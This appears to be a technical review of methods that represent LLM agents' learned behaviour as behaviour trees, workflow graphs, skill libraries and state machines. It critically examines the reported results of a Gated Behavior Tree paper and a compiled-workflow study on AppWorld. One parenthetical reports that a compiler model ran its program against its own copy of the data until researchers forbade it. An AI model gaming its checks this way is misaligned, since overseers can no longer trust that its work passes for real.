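# Representing an LLM Agent's Learned Behaviour as Explicit, Verifiable Structures Outside Its Weights

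## Agents, traces and macros

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and continues it. An LLM agent is a program that connects an LLM to tools, so that its output can open files, click buttons or change a calendar. The agent's way of doing a task normally exists only in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and in the logs of past runs. Since 2025, and mostly in 2026, researchers have tried to represent it explicitly outside the model by searching the logs for recurring sequences of actions and organising them into trees, graphs, libraries of small programs and state machines. People can read and test these structures, and computers can run some of them.

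### The agent loop

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs a typical agent loop, which Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) describes. The program builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running the command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer, and a single user request can take hundreds of tool calls. Each new prompt contains all of the previous one, so the prompt keeps growing. Once it passes a certain length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter substitute.

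The model's weights stay fixed, and only its input text changes. Researchers call this unaltered network the base model to distinguish it from what they build around it.

A primitive action is a single tool call. A trace is the ordered record of one run, including the agent's actions, their arguments and the results. Agents take tens to hundreds of steps per task, according to *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez et al., 2026), and nobody writes down the pattern behind those steps. A coding agent may cycle through searching, editing and executing for an hour, but its trace is one long list that doesn't mark where each phase begins or ends. The trace may also lack the model's full reasoning. In the entries that Codex feeds back to the model, the reasoning behind a call appears as a short readable summary next to an encrypted block.

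An agent's policy is whatever determines its next action in each situation. A thermostat's policy is a single rule that anybody can read. An LLM agent's policy is the combined effect of its weights, its instructions and the transcript so far. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Traversal-as-Policy* that agents are hard to debug, certify and improve when their policy is hidden in weights and logs.

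Suppose a reviewer wants to know whether a household agent looks in drawers before it looks on shelves. The reviewer can't look this up in the weights, and each transcript covers only one run. *ATLAS* (2026), which presents a method for learning models of agents' strategies from their traces, starts from the observation that a record of one execution does not necessarily explain the broader strategy behind it. Testing has the same limit, because even a hundred successful runs don't establish what the agent will do if a user words the next request differently.

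Reusing earlier work is also difficult, and failing to do so is expensive. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks every week to move the wake-up alarm half an hour later and switch off the others. Each time, a basic agent explores the available operations, reads their documentation, picks one, checks the result and corrects itself, and the user pays for the whole procedure again. A fixed script would cost almost nothing to run, but it would probably break on the first request that named a different alarm.

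### Two searches and one loop

*SKILL-DISCO* (Guo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses two household traces to show what a reusable procedure could look like. In the first, the agent is looking for a book. It goes to drawer 1 and opens it, does the same with drawer 2, goes to the desk and then the bed, and takes the book. In the second, it is looking for a mug. It tries one shelf, then another, opens drawer 1 and then drawer 2, and takes the mug.

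Compared position by position, the two traces differ in either the action or its argument at all seven positions. A search for identical runs of actions finds four steps that appear in both traces, which are going to drawer 1, opening it, going to drawer 2 and opening it. But "open drawer 1, then drawer 2" is a poor lesson to draw, and those steps did not even find the book.

The two traces share a loop: go to a place, open it if it opens, check for the object, repeat until the object is found, then take it. The place and the object are parameters, whose values differ between runs. A macro is a reusable sequence of primitive actions that serves one purpose, like this search. Li and colleagues give examples from other settings, such as inspecting a failing test and opening the file it refers to, or filling in the rest of a web form and submitting it. A macro becomes a skill when somebody packages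 it with a name, parameters and a description, so that a model can call it or read it. The household search might become `find_and_take(object)`.

The loop includes a step, "check for the object", that isn't among the actions in either trace. We infer it from where the agent moved on and where it stopped. Other rules fit the same evidence. Both runs happen to visit exactly four places, so "visit four places, open whatever opens, then take the object" reproduces them just as well, and ruling it out takes more traces or some common sense. The loop also doesn't specify which place to visit next, so that choice has to come from a model or a fixed list.

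### Four forms

Researchers arrange macros and actions in four main forms. In a behaviour tree like Li and colleagues', each node is a macro and its children are the macros that may follow it, so every path from the root to a successful leaf is one complete way of doing a task. For example, a node for finding an object might have one branch that leads to heating it and another that leads to putting it on the desk. No path may return to an earlier node, so the whole search loop would have to sit inside a single node.

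A workflow graph shows the steps of a task, with arrows that fix which step follows which, and it may contain loops. For the alarm request, the steps would be, in order, reading the alarms, picking out the one the user means, computing the new time, setting it, disabling the others and confirming the change. A skill library is a collection of skills with no fixed order. With `find_and_take` in its library, an agent could fetch the mug in one call instead of the seven actions in the trace. A finite-state machine is a finite set of states with labelled transitions between them. The two household traces fit into a machine with a starting state and one state each for having just moved, opened something or taken something.

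"Structure" is the general word for all four. Researchers build each of them from what the agent did, without examining its weights, so the methods work on models whose weights are private. Because behaviour is the only evidence, researchers cannot use these structures to distinguish two models that arrive at the same actions through different internal processes.

### Origins

The idea of saving a solved problem as a reusable unit is more than fifty years old. STRIPS, a planning program for a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute, had a logical description of what must be true before each action and what the action makes true or false. To fetch a box from the next room, it would find a two-step plan: go through a particular door, then push a particular box back through it. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) added a procedure that replaced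 constants, such as that door and box, with parameters and stored the plan as a single macro action. The paper compares STRIPS with and without stored macros on a sequence of five problems. Macros reduced the total time on the fourth from 14 minutes 9 seconds to 4 minutes 37 seconds, but on the third only from 7:03 to 6:34. STRIPS could not solve the fifth without them. Because STRIPS had proved that every step could be taken, each stored plan also recorded which facts a step relied on and which earlier step had supplied them. An LLM agent's trace does not come with a record of these dependencies. In the book trace, the agent opened two drawers that had no bearing on where the book was, but a reader can tell this only from the outcome.

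Programming by demonstration took its examples from people instead of a planner. Cypher's *Eager* (1991), a system from Apple, monitored the user's activity. When it detected a repeating pattern, it wrote a program to finish the job, such as copying the subject line of every remaining message into a list. It could not handle conditionals, so it could not have written the household loop, which includes the step "open it if it opens".

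Process mining, which began in the late 1990s, did something similar for whole organisations, using the event logs of their business software. In a 1999 research proposal, van der Aalst defined it as "distilling a structured process description from a set of real executions". Two of its tasks apply to agents almost unchanged. Discovery builds a model from a log, and conformance checking compares a model with a log to find deviations. Van der Aalst's warning in *Process Mining* that a log holds only examples of behaviour and is likely to be incomplete also applies to agents. It is often easy to model the most common 80% of cases, but the remaining 20% often contain most of the performance and compliance problems. A model mined only from an agent's typical successes will probably miss most of the agent's problems too.

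Researchers in this line of work began using language models in 2023. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 play Minecraft by writing programs. The system ran each program, passed errors and feedback from the game back to GPT-4 for revision, and stored the program in a library once a second instance of GPT-4 judged the task complete. For a new task, it retrieved the five stored programs whose descriptions matched most closely. The method did not require access to GPT-4's weights, which the researchers did not have. On four unseen tasks in a fresh world, Voyager took an average of 18 to 21 rounds of prompting per task with the library and 26 to 36 without it. AutoGPT, a separate agent that had solved none of the four tasks, solved three of them at least once when it could use Voyager's library. There were only three attempts per task, so the exact figures deserve little weight,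 but AutoGPT's improvement suggests that some of the benefit came from the library itself and not only from the agent that wrote it.

*Automatic Macro Mining from Interaction Traces at Scale* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024; first released in late 2023) extracts reusable macros from records of phone app use that, unlike Voyager's programs, were not made for reuse. The traces came from people and from a crawler that acted at random. A language model identified tasks that a user could do on each screen, such as creating a reminder. The software then merged each app's traces into one graph and took the shortest route to each task. For the reminder, this reduced eight recorded actions to four, and the model added a final tap on "save" that was missing from the trace. The researchers extracted more than 23,000 macros from 4,189 traces in one public dataset. They also replayed 60 macros from a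 second dataset on emulated phones, and 76.7% reached the right final screen. That is a respectable rate for macros mined from random tapping, but nearly a quarter of the macros tested did not work, even though they looked like valid procedures.

### What a structure is for

In the newer work the traces come from LLM agents themselves, and researchers differ on how to use the resulting structures. Li and colleagues use a tree to direct the model: the tree determines which macro may come next, and the base model carries out each one. García-Carrasco and colleagues replace the model with ordinary code wherever code can do the step, and call the model only where the graph declares a call. Guo and colleagues leave the model in charge of the task and let it call a skill when one fits. Cho and colleagues use state machines to describe the agent without choosing any of its actions, aiming to predict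 its next step and recognise a run that is heading for failure.

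## Letting the structure direct the model: Gated Behavior Trees

In a long task, small error rates compound. Suppose a coding task takes thirteen macros, a mistake in any of them ruins it, and the agent gets each one right 93% of the time. It will finish about 39% of its tasks. Raising the 93% to 98.3% would let it finish 80%. A tree that made the agent slightly more reliable at each step could therefore double its success rate without making the model any more capable.

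Li and colleagues argue from this kind of failure that a tree should direct the agent. They say an agent drifts because its choice of next step is unconstrained and because it keeps rereading a transcript that grows longer and messier. A safety filter helps little because it can block a bad action but can't supply a good one. Their Gated Behavior Tree (GBT) limits the agent to macros that came next in earlier successful runs. The gates are coded checks that can block a risky primitive action before it runs.

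The paper's main result comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. OpenAI's gpt-4o resolved 34.6% of them without the tree and 73.6% with it, using the same weights. That gain is unusually large, and some of the paper's other figures make it harder to believe.

### From logs to a tree

The logs come from OpenHands, an open platform that runs agents in a sandbox and records each action and its effects. A program cuts each log into macros by fixed rules. It starts a new macro when a file changes, when a process such as a test run starts or stops, when the browser reaches a new domain or submits a form, or when the agent switches to a different kind of tool. If an agent searches a code base, opens two files, edits one and runs the tests, the program cuts the log at the edit and at the test run, giving one macro for finding the code, one for changing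 it and one for testing it.

The rules cut the same log in the same places every time, and anyone can check a cut against the log. But they detect only changes in the environment. If the agent reads a file, realises its theory of the bug is wrong and starts looking for something else, nothing outside the model has changed, so the rules make no cut and the macro continues.

The method uses a language model only after the trace has been cut into segments, when gpt-4o writes a short description of each one. The tree depends on these descriptions having a stable meaning. For traces that are unsafe or involve risky actions, Li and colleagues therefore reword the summarising prompt five times and discard the trace if the results disagree. Their only numerical limit for this test is on how far the segment boundaries may move, but the boundaries are set by fixed rules and can't move at all. The descriptions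 can change, and the test sets no numerical limit on how much.

Each successful trace then becomes a path through the tree, ending in a leaf that marks success. When a new macro closely resembles one already at that point, a merge rule with its own thresholds combines the two into one node. All the paths start at a single root, whose 21 children are task families such as code editing, test debugging, web browsing and form filling.

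A router picks the family for a new task by comparing texts. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, a vector, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align, with 1 for the same direction. Each family has between two and eight short descriptions, and the family's score *s* is the task's similarity to the closest of them. The router converts the 21 scores into probabilities:

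p(family) = exp(s / 0.05) ÷ the sum of exp(s / 0.05) over all families

If the best probability is below 55%, the agent works on the task without the tree. For example, a task might score 0.80 for test debugging, 0.70 for code editing and 0.50 for each of the other nineteen families. Test debugging then gets a probability of 85%, and the run starts in that part of the tree. If code editing scored 0.79 instead, the probability for test debugging would drop to 54% and the agent would work without the tree.

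The formula measures how far the best family is ahead of the others, so a task that resembles none of them can still pass. A task that scored 0.30 for one family and 0.10 for each of the other twenty would get 73%. This mismatch can only be detected later, when the agent starts proposing steps.

### Choosing the next step

At each node, the base model proposes its next step in a few words. The program that walks the tree embeds the proposal and compares it with the description of every child macro. If the similarity is 0.78 or more, the program advances to the matching child. Between 0.70 and 0.78, it also advances but lists the step for later inspection. Below 0.70, it lets the model work without steering for a limited number of steps, which the paper calls safe exploration.

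Suppose the task is to fix a date parser that crashes on an empty string, and the agent has just run the failing test. The model proposes to "look at the function where the error was raised". The node has three children, with these invented similarities:

| Child macro | Similarity to the proposal |
|---|---|
| Open the source file that the failing test refers to | 0.83 |
| Search the repository for other uses of the function | 0.72 |
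| Edit the function and rerun the test | 0.61 |

The best match is above 0.78, so the program instructs the model to carry out only that macro. The model still chooses the primitive actions, such as which command opens the file, and the gates check any risky ones. A vaguer proposal like "investigate the problem" might match the same child at only 0.74, and the run would advance with the step recorded as doubtful. If the model proposed to check whether a newer release of the library fixes the bug, the best match might be 0.58, and the run would leave the tree.

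Each child's full score is its similarity plus half the success rate of past runs through it in similar circumstances. If opening the file had led to success 40% of the time and searching for other uses 80%, the scores would be 0.83 + 0.20 = 1.03 and 0.72 + 0.40 = 1.12. The agent would then search the repository, even though the model's proposed action was closer to opening the file.

Such reversals may not be rare. On the coding test, the best match scores 0.15 higher than the next on average, and a difference of 30 percentage points in success rate is enough to cancel that lead. The path through the tree therefore doesn't reliably show what the model would have done by itself. Including the success rates does help a little, as the score on SWE-bench Verified falls from 73.6% to 71.1% without them.

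Li and colleagues claim to control the agent's sequence of steps only in covered runs. A run is covered if the router gave one family a probability of at least 0.55 and never switched to another, every macro matched an existing child at 0.70 or better, and the program never resorted to safe exploration. Coverage is the share of runs that are covered. The router rechecks the family every three macros, so a coding task that turns into a browsing task can stop being covered partway through. A run that follows the tree for eleven macros and leaves it at the twelfth can also lose its covered status. For runs that aren't covered, they claim only that the global gates still check risky actions.

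The router caused most of the uncovered runs. On SWE-bench Verified, 14% of runs were uncovered but only 3.9% involved safe exploration. On GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, the figures were 27% and 2.9%.

Once a run was in the tree, the matches were mostly close. The average best similarity was 0.84 for coding, 0.82 for web tasks and 0.87 for GPQA. In coding, 7.1% of steps fell in the doubtful band between the thresholds, which is about one step per task, as a run averaged 12.8 macros. However, gpt-4o wrote both the proposals and the macro descriptions, and shared phrasing probably raised these similarities. The paper gives no such diagnostics for other models.

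### Memory, recovery and repair

With the tree, the model gets four things before each step instead of rereading the whole transcript: a summary of the task, the descriptions of the macros it has visited, the next macro, and a note of at most 300 tokens (words or parts of words) on the current situation. Li and colleagues call the list of visited macros the spine.

This change accounts for a good part of the gain. The researchers ran the tree on SWE-bench Verified with the spine and with an ordinary transcript, cut to fit a limit on input length. At 8,000 tokens, the tree scored 72.6% with the spine and 44.8% with the transcript. At 32,000 tokens, it scored 73.6% with the spine and 60.6% with the transcript, and the transcript score was still improving. They didn't test limits above 32,000 tokens, so a model that can use a much longer transcript might need the spine less.

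When a run stalls, the program takes over planning from the model and uses the tree to choose the next steps. A run counts as stalled if three macros in a row change nothing, if the gates block the same kind of risky action three times within five steps, or if the model twice proposes an equivalent step without progress. The program then looks for success leaves from similar tasks in a similar environment. It rules out macros that can't work in the current state, for instance because a required file is missing, and finds the path of up to eight macros to one of the leaves with the lowest total score, where each macro scores 1 + 0.5 × its risk level.

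Suppose one path has three macros with risk levels of 0, 2 and 2, and another has four macros with no risk. The shorter path totals 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 and the longer one totals 4, so the program takes the longer one. If no feasible path exists, it ends the run as a failure.

With recovery switched on, 67 runs on SWE-bench Verified stalled, and 42 of them went on to succeed. But recovery raised the total number of successes only from 351 to 368, so many of those 42 would probably have succeeded anyway. The paper also reports 85 stalled runs with recovery switched off. Recovery begins after a stall, so the two counts should be about the same, unless it sometimes starts before a run meets the definition of a stall.

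The tree is repaired between runs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnoses covered runs that failed, using the list of macros each run visited, and identifies the earliest node where a different next step might have avoided the failure. The program then retrieves up to 50 successful endings from similar tasks, finds the path with the best-matching node, and copies that node's next macro into the tree as a new option. Regression tests replay old runs to screen each change.

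Repair raised the coding score from 50.2% to 73.6%, more than half of the total gain. The paper's ablations, which remove one component at a time to measure its contribution, don't account for most of this increase. The score fell by 3.8 points (to 69.8%) without the search for similar successes, by 2.5 without the success rates, and by 1.2 without the regression tests. Together, these losses come to 7.5 of the 23.4 points that repair added.

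The repair model's own ability could explain some of the rest, but it can't easily explain all of it either. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which made the repairs, is a much stronger programmer than gpt-4o, and its judgement enters the tree through them. But it resolves 54.4% of the issues on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard that runs every model in the same minimal agent, and gpt-4o with the repaired tree scored 19 points higher.

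### Results with gpt-4o

Li and colleagues ran each task three times and took the majority outcome. Besides SWE-bench Verified and GPQA, their main tests include WebArena, which has 812 tasks on working copies of websites. The trees used to get these figures came from the logs of other benchmarks.

| System | SWE-bench Verified | WebArena | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o in OpenHands | 34.6% | 19.7% | 58.7% |
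| With global gates only | 38.8% | 19.3% | 59.2% |
| With the tree before repair | 50.2% | 53.0% | 78.8% |
| With the repaired tree | 73.6% | 66.9% | 87.3% |
| Coverage of the repaired tree | 86.0% | 78.0% | 73.0% |

The global gates cut the share of coding runs with a safety violation from 2.8% to 0.8%, but they barely changed how many tasks the agent completed. Almost all of the improvement in success therefore came with the tree and the components attached to it. The agent also used 126,000 tokens per coding task instead of 208,000.

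To check whether the tree helped only because it covered easier tasks, Li and colleagues compared the agent with and without the tree on exactly the tasks the tree covered. The agent solved 171 of the 430 covered coding tasks with global gates alone and 345 with the tree. On the 633 covered WebArena tasks, the count rose from 125 to 509. The tree also covered 84.6% of the coding tasks that the gates-only agent had failed and 88.1% of those it had solved, so easy tasks can't explain the difference.

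The comparison is still slightly biased in the tree's favor. A run is labeled covered only when it ends, and a run that is going wrong is more likely to produce odd proposals that disqualify it, so the covered group may leave out some of the tree's failures. The totals for all 500 issues don't have this problem. Across those issues, the tree turned 192 failures into successes and 18 successes into failures.

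The thresholds seem sensible. When Li and colleagues lowered or raised both by 0.02, coverage ranged from 89.4% to 82.1%, while the overall score stayed within 0.2 points of 73.6%. Their percentages imply that each change moved between 15 and 20 tasks in or out of coverage, and that the agent solved roughly three in ten of those tasks with or without the tree directing it. A weak match gave the agent no advantage, as one would expect if the tree helps by supplying the right next step.

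The repaired tree also improved other agents. SWE-Agent rose from 36.0% to 64.8%, AutoCodeRover from 31.6% to 60.2%, and Aider from 28.8% to 55.0%. Before repair, the tree had raised the scores of these three and the OpenHands agent by 14 to 16 points each. Repair added another 12 or 13 points for the three and 23 for OpenHands, perhaps because the repairs were prompted by OpenHands's failures. The gain of 26 to 29 points is therefore more relevant to anyone who wants to attach such a tree to a different agent.

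### Where the numbers don't fit

The 34.6% baseline that Li and colleagues start from is ordinary for gpt-4o. Princeton's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard lists the same version of the model at 29.8%, and *Satori-SWE* (2025), a paper on training smaller coding models, lists gpt-4o in four different agents at between 23.0% and 38.8%. Their result with the tree, however, is almost twice the highest of those four scores.

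Comparing trees built from different logs reveals a problem. Li and colleagues used three designs to keep test material out of the tree. In the main design, they built the tree only from other benchmarks. In the second, they split the test benchmark into fifths, built a tree from four and tested it on the remaining one. The third is a stricter version of this split that holds out whole code repositories, whole websites or one scientific field. Each cell below gives the score with the repaired tree, then gpt-4o's score without it.

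| Source of the tree | SWE-bench Verified | WebArena | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other benchmarks | 73.6% (34.6%) | 66.9% (19.7%) | 87.3% (58.7%) |
| Four-fifths of the same benchmark | 63.1% (34.2%) | 65.1% (19.5%) | 63.0% (53.5%) |
| Same benchmark, with whole repositories, sites or fields held out | 68.8% (33.2%) | 59.1% (18.4%) | 86.8% (57.1%) |

Trees built from other benchmarks did better on all three tests than trees built from tasks like the ones in the test, with a gap of 24 points on GPQA. One would expect the trees built from similar tasks to do at least as well. More logs, or more varied ones, might explain the advantage, but they wouldn't explain why the design with whole fields held out reached 86.8%. That design also uses only GPQA questions and is meant to be harder than the split into fifths. Those two designs come out in the expected order only on WebArena. Li and colleagues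 don't discuss the reversal.

Repair seems to be involved in the reversed ranking. Before repair, the coding tree from other benchmarks scored 50.2% and the one with whole repositories held out scored 55.6%, as expected. Repair then added 23.4 points to the first and 13.2 to the second. For the failures used in repair to explain this difference, failures on unrelated tasks would have to be more useful for learning to fix GitHub issues than failures on GitHub issues, which seems unlikely.

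The source logs make this harder to accept. The logs used for coding came from six benchmarks, including HumanEvalFix, a set of short broken functions, and BIRD, a set of database query tasks. The logs used for WebArena came only from MiniWoB++, a collection of small web exercises that mostly take a few clicks on one page. The average WebArena run had 8.6 macros, and every macro in a covered run had to match a child already in the tree. Such small exercises seem unlikely to supply paths that long for 78% of WebArena tasks.

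The GPQA result is the least believable of the three. Without any tree, scores range from 53.5% to 58.7% across the designs, on the same 448 questions. The source of the tree can't explain this range because the agent isn't using one. Run-to-run variation also seems too small to explain it, since repeated runs of the unaided agent had a standard deviation of only 0.9 points.

On the 327 questions that the tree covered, the agent answered 198 correctly with gates only and 320, or 97.9%, with the tree. If steps fail independently, the tree would have had to cut the agent's error rate per macro about twentyfold, from about 10.5% to 0.5%. The same calculation for the covered coding tasks gives only a fourfold cut, from 7% to 1.7%. A better order of steps can stop a model from skipping a calculation, but it can't teach the model a chemical reaction it doesn't know, and the agent couldn't look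 one up because web browsing was off. Li and colleagues credit the improvement to sequences such as deriving an intermediate quantity, computing it and choosing the answer. Yet a derivation written only in the model's own text changes no file, process, web page or tool, so their cutting rules would not detect it as a separate macro.

The lower GPQA result, a rise from 53.5% to 63.0%, is plausible for an agent that works more methodically. The higher one, 87.3%, should not count as evidence until somebody explains it. The coding and web results are stronger evidence because the gains are large in every design, at least 28.9 points on SWE-bench Verified and 40.7 on WebArena. But they come from the same experiments, so an undetected error that affected GPQA could have affected them too.

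The choice of task families is a smaller concern. Li and colleagues derived the 21 families by inspecting benchmarks and wrote their descriptions from benchmark and task definitions. If those benchmarks included the ones used for testing, the router was partly fitted to the test, even in the design that excluded all traces from the test benchmark. That would mainly raise coverage and would not by itself give the agent a way to fix a bug.

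### Small models on a large model's tree

If the tree holds the policy, a weaker model should be able to follow it. Li and colleagues tested this with two models of about 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models. On SWE-bench Verified, the tree raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking from 14.0% to 58.8% and Llama 3 8B from 12.6% to 46.4%. On WebArena, it raised the Qwen model from 9.1% to 37.3% and the Llama model from 8.3% to 33.9%.

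The Qwen results come from the split into fifths, where gpt-4o reached 63.1% on coding and 65.1% on the web, although the paper's abstract puts them right after gpt-4o's 73.6% and attributes them to "the same distilled tree". In that split, the Qwen model comes within 5 points of gpt-4o on coding but is 28 points behind on the web. A tree that supplies the right order of steps evidently doesn't make up for the model's difficulty in carrying them out on a web page.

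The coding scores would be unusually high for models of this size. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) lists official SWE-bench Verified results, including 18.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model built for software engineering, 45.0% for the 14-billion-parameter FrogMini and 53.6% for the 32-billion-parameter FrogBoss, the last two from November 2025. With the tree, a general-purpose Llama model from 2024 would score slightly higher than FrogMini, and the Qwen model would beat FrogBoss, which is four times its size.

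The small models may have had help from a larger one. Before each macro, a language model condenses the latest tool output into the short note on the current situation, and it is prompted to include the exact targets and "the next concrete steps to realize the macro". The paper doesn't name this model. If it was gpt-4o, a much larger model did some of the reasoning at every step, and the results are weaker evidence for the tree. Rerunning the test with the 8B model writing its own notes would show how well it does without that help.

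Some of the gain also seems to reflect a low baseline. On GPQA, where guessing would give 25%, the Qwen model scored 34.0% without the tree and 60.5% with it. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives scores for Qwen3-8B, a text-only relative, on a different selection of GPQA questions: 62.0% when it reasons at length before answering and 39.3% when it doesn't. The low baseline suggests that the agent setup was interfering with the model's reasoning. If so, the tree restored an ability the model already had, which is useful but isn't a transfer of policy from a larger model.

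### The same test in 2026

SWE-bench Verified has lost much of its value since Li and colleagues chose it. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports on 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently. Experienced engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, well above the earlier error rate estimate of 5–10% given on Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page.

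If those 82 problems are practically unsolvable without inside knowledge, as OpenAI's description suggests, only about 418 fair ones remain. With the tree, gpt-4o solved 368 problems, which would be 88% of the fair ones. That is surprisingly high, given that the model solves about a third of the benchmark without the tree.

OpenAI also found that every recent model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks, so their training data must have included those tasks. Similar exposure in gpt-4o would not explain the tree's advantage, because the same model produced both scores. But that exposure could make the tree look more general than it is, if the tree mostly helped gpt-4o use fixes it had partly memorized.

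Newer models now beat this result without using a tree. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% and Qwen 3.8 27B, a fairly small model, at 86.0%. Both ran in a plain loop with a command line as their only tool. A tree could now add at most three points to the best model's score on this benchmark. It might still make runs cheaper, since the leading models use between half a million and a million tokens per task, but DeepSeek V4 Pro already scores 96.4% for ten cents per task. A fair test of the tree now needs longer tasks on which current models still lose track of what to do.

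Nobody appears to have run that test. Li and colleagues don't provide code, the size of their tree or the number of logs behind it, and no replication or run with a 2026 model had been found by early December. One other paper, *DS-GBT*, uses the name. Chian and Zhai (2026) had a language model write gated trees from safety rules, and their agent completed 75.8% of its tasks in a simulated city. They didn't mine logs, so their result doesn't show whether a tree built from old traces can direct a model.

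The closest evidence from newer models concerns customer service. *PolicyGuide* (2026) uses GPT 5.4 to turn written policies into workflows, one for each of three areas of the τ²-bench benchmark, and the researchers check each workflow by hand against its policy. While the agent works, a separate verifier tracks its progress through the workflow and returns specific corrections when it goes wrong. The system had the best overall score on a measure that requires an agent to complete a task in all four attempts, and it worked with agents built on different models. This suggests that keeping the order of steps outside the model can still help in 2026, at least where a company has already written that order down.

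## Replacing the model with code where possible: compiled workflows

An agent that follows a Gated Behavior Tree still calls the model for every macro. García-Carrasco and colleagues argue that a recurring task, such as the weekly alarm request, shouldn't need this. They have a language model work out the procedure once, from traces of successful runs, and write it as a workflow that calls a model only for decisions that code can't make. They call this compiling, by analogy with the translation of source code into machine code.

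Compiling workflows depends on how much of an agent's work is regular enough for code. *AUTO* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) measured this on four office tasks, such as sorting support tickets, by giving gpt-5.4-mini each input at least twice and comparing the outputs of every step. Of 560 recorded steps, 87.1% produced exactly the same output each time. Outputs always matched for sorting tickets and extracting fields, but only 17.5% of the time for written summaries. Even so, code can't always replace a consistent step. The compiler failed on field extraction because none of its methods could produce the structured records the task required.

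### Three kinds of step

García-Carrasco and colleagues divide steps by what each one can produce.

| Kind of step | What it produces | What runs it | What the result must match |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXECUTE | The result of a calculation or tool call | Ordinary code | The state of the system it changes |
| DECIDE | One answer from a list, a point on a scale or a probability | A decision model, which answers such questions cheaply | The declared answers |
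| GENERATE | Any text or value in a given format | A general language model | The format only |

Each step specifies either the next step or a table that gives the next step for each possible answer. A program called the engine runs the steps in that order. If a DECIDE step offers "earlier" and "later" and the model returns anything else, the engine stops the run, but it can't detect a wrong choice between the two.

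Free text from a GENERATE step never selects the next step. This rule doesn't limit what a workflow can do, because the engine could only follow text that named an available route, and choosing among named routes is already a DECIDE step. The rule also lets a reviewer see every possible route before the workflow runs.

### Moving an alarm

Suppose the request is to move the wake-up alarm 40 minutes earlier and disable the rest. In a simplified workflow that the researchers use as an illustration, the run goes like this (the alarms are invented):

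1. EXECUTE: read the alarms on the phone, which are 7:00 "wake-up", 13:00 "medicine" and 22:30 "go to sleep".
2. DECIDE: ask which of these the user means, with "none of them" as a fourth option. The model picks "wake-up".
3. DECIDE: ask whether to move it earlier or later. The model picks "earlier".
4. EXECUTE: set the alarm to 6:20.
5. EXECUTE: disable the other two.
6. EXECUTE: mark the task as complete.

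If the model answers "none of them" at step 2, a GENERATE step writes an explanation and the run ends. Either way, the workflow calls a model at most twice. The options at step 2 come from the phone during the run, so the workflow can handle alarms that did not exist when the compiler wrote it. At step 3, both answers lead to the same next step, and the code uses the answer in its calculation.

The workflow the compiler produced has 14 EXECUTE steps, two DECIDE steps and no GENERATE step. The model decides only whether the request concerns the wake-up or the bedtime alarm, and whether the change is to an earlier or later time. Code then finds the matching alarm and chooses the route.

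### The AppWorld test

García-Carrasco and colleagues tested their compiler on AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates nine everyday apps and checks the final state of their databases, including for unwanted changes. The tasks were the alarm task, following all artists of a given genre with enough followers, and removing songs released before or after a given year. An agent based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash supplied traces for 46 instances of the three tasks, and the researchers held out another 30 instances, ten per task.

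The same model acted as the compiler. It received the traces, the format for workflows and a sandbox containing only the traced instances, but no description of the tasks. It wrote a workflow, ran it, compared the resulting changes with those in the traces, and repaired what didn't match. (In an early attempt, the compiler ran its program against its own copy of the data, and the researchers then ruled this out.)

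| Task | Held-out instances solved: workflow / agent | Model calls per run: workflow / agent | Cost of 1,000 runs: workflow / agent | Runs to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists | 10 / 10 | 1.0 / 9.3 | $0.02 / $2.25 | 50 |
| Alarms | 10 / 9 | 2.0 / 7.7 | $0.03 / $1.57 | 41 |
| Songs | 10 / 10 | 0 / 13.3 | $0 / $4.11 | 31 |

The median agent run cost 98 times as much as the median workflow run and took 46 seconds instead of 0.6. The workflows succeeded in 30 out of 30 runs and the agent in 29, which is not a meaningful difference. In its one failure, the agent changed the right alarms but returned the new time where the benchmark expected no answer. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%.

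Most of the saving comes from no longer rereading a transcript. The agent sent about 90,000 input tokens per run, while the workflow sent 452. Using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash instead of the decision model for the DECIDE steps raised the workflow's cost sevenfold, but it was still a twentieth of the agent's. Putting all the traces for a task into one prompt and asking the model to write a program for the new instance also solved all 30 instances, but at three times the agent's cost. The traces evidently contained enough information, and compiling saves money because a model reads them only once.

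The break-even point is the cost of the traces and compilation divided by the saving per run. For the song task, that is $0.126 ÷ $0.00411, or 31 runs. *Compiled AI* (Alterovitz and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar figure, about 17 runs, for a system in which a language model writes code for business workflows. A user who moves an alarm once a week would need 41 weeks to recover the initial six cents. The saving therefore matters mainly to a company that handles the same request for thousands of people. A single user is more likely to notice that the alarm moves in under a second.

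### What one trace leaves out

When the compiler had only one trace, the alarm workflow solved 4 of 10 held-out instances, the song workflow 2, and the artist workflow all 10. With three traces, the alarm and song workflows also solved all 10. A single alarm trace shows one alarm being moved in one direction, so the compiler treated both the alarm and the direction as fixed. It also wrote code to read the one sentence it had seen, and that code failed on sentences that differed.

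Three traces were enough here partly because the test was narrow. The held-out instances had new users, databases and dates, but every request also appeared in the full set of traces. The workflows compiled from three traces were probably tested on some new requests, since each task has six or eight requests, but these used the same sentence template with different values. Nobody tested a request like "I can sleep in tomorrow, so push my alarm back". The results with one trace suggest that code written to read one kind of sentence could easily fail on it.

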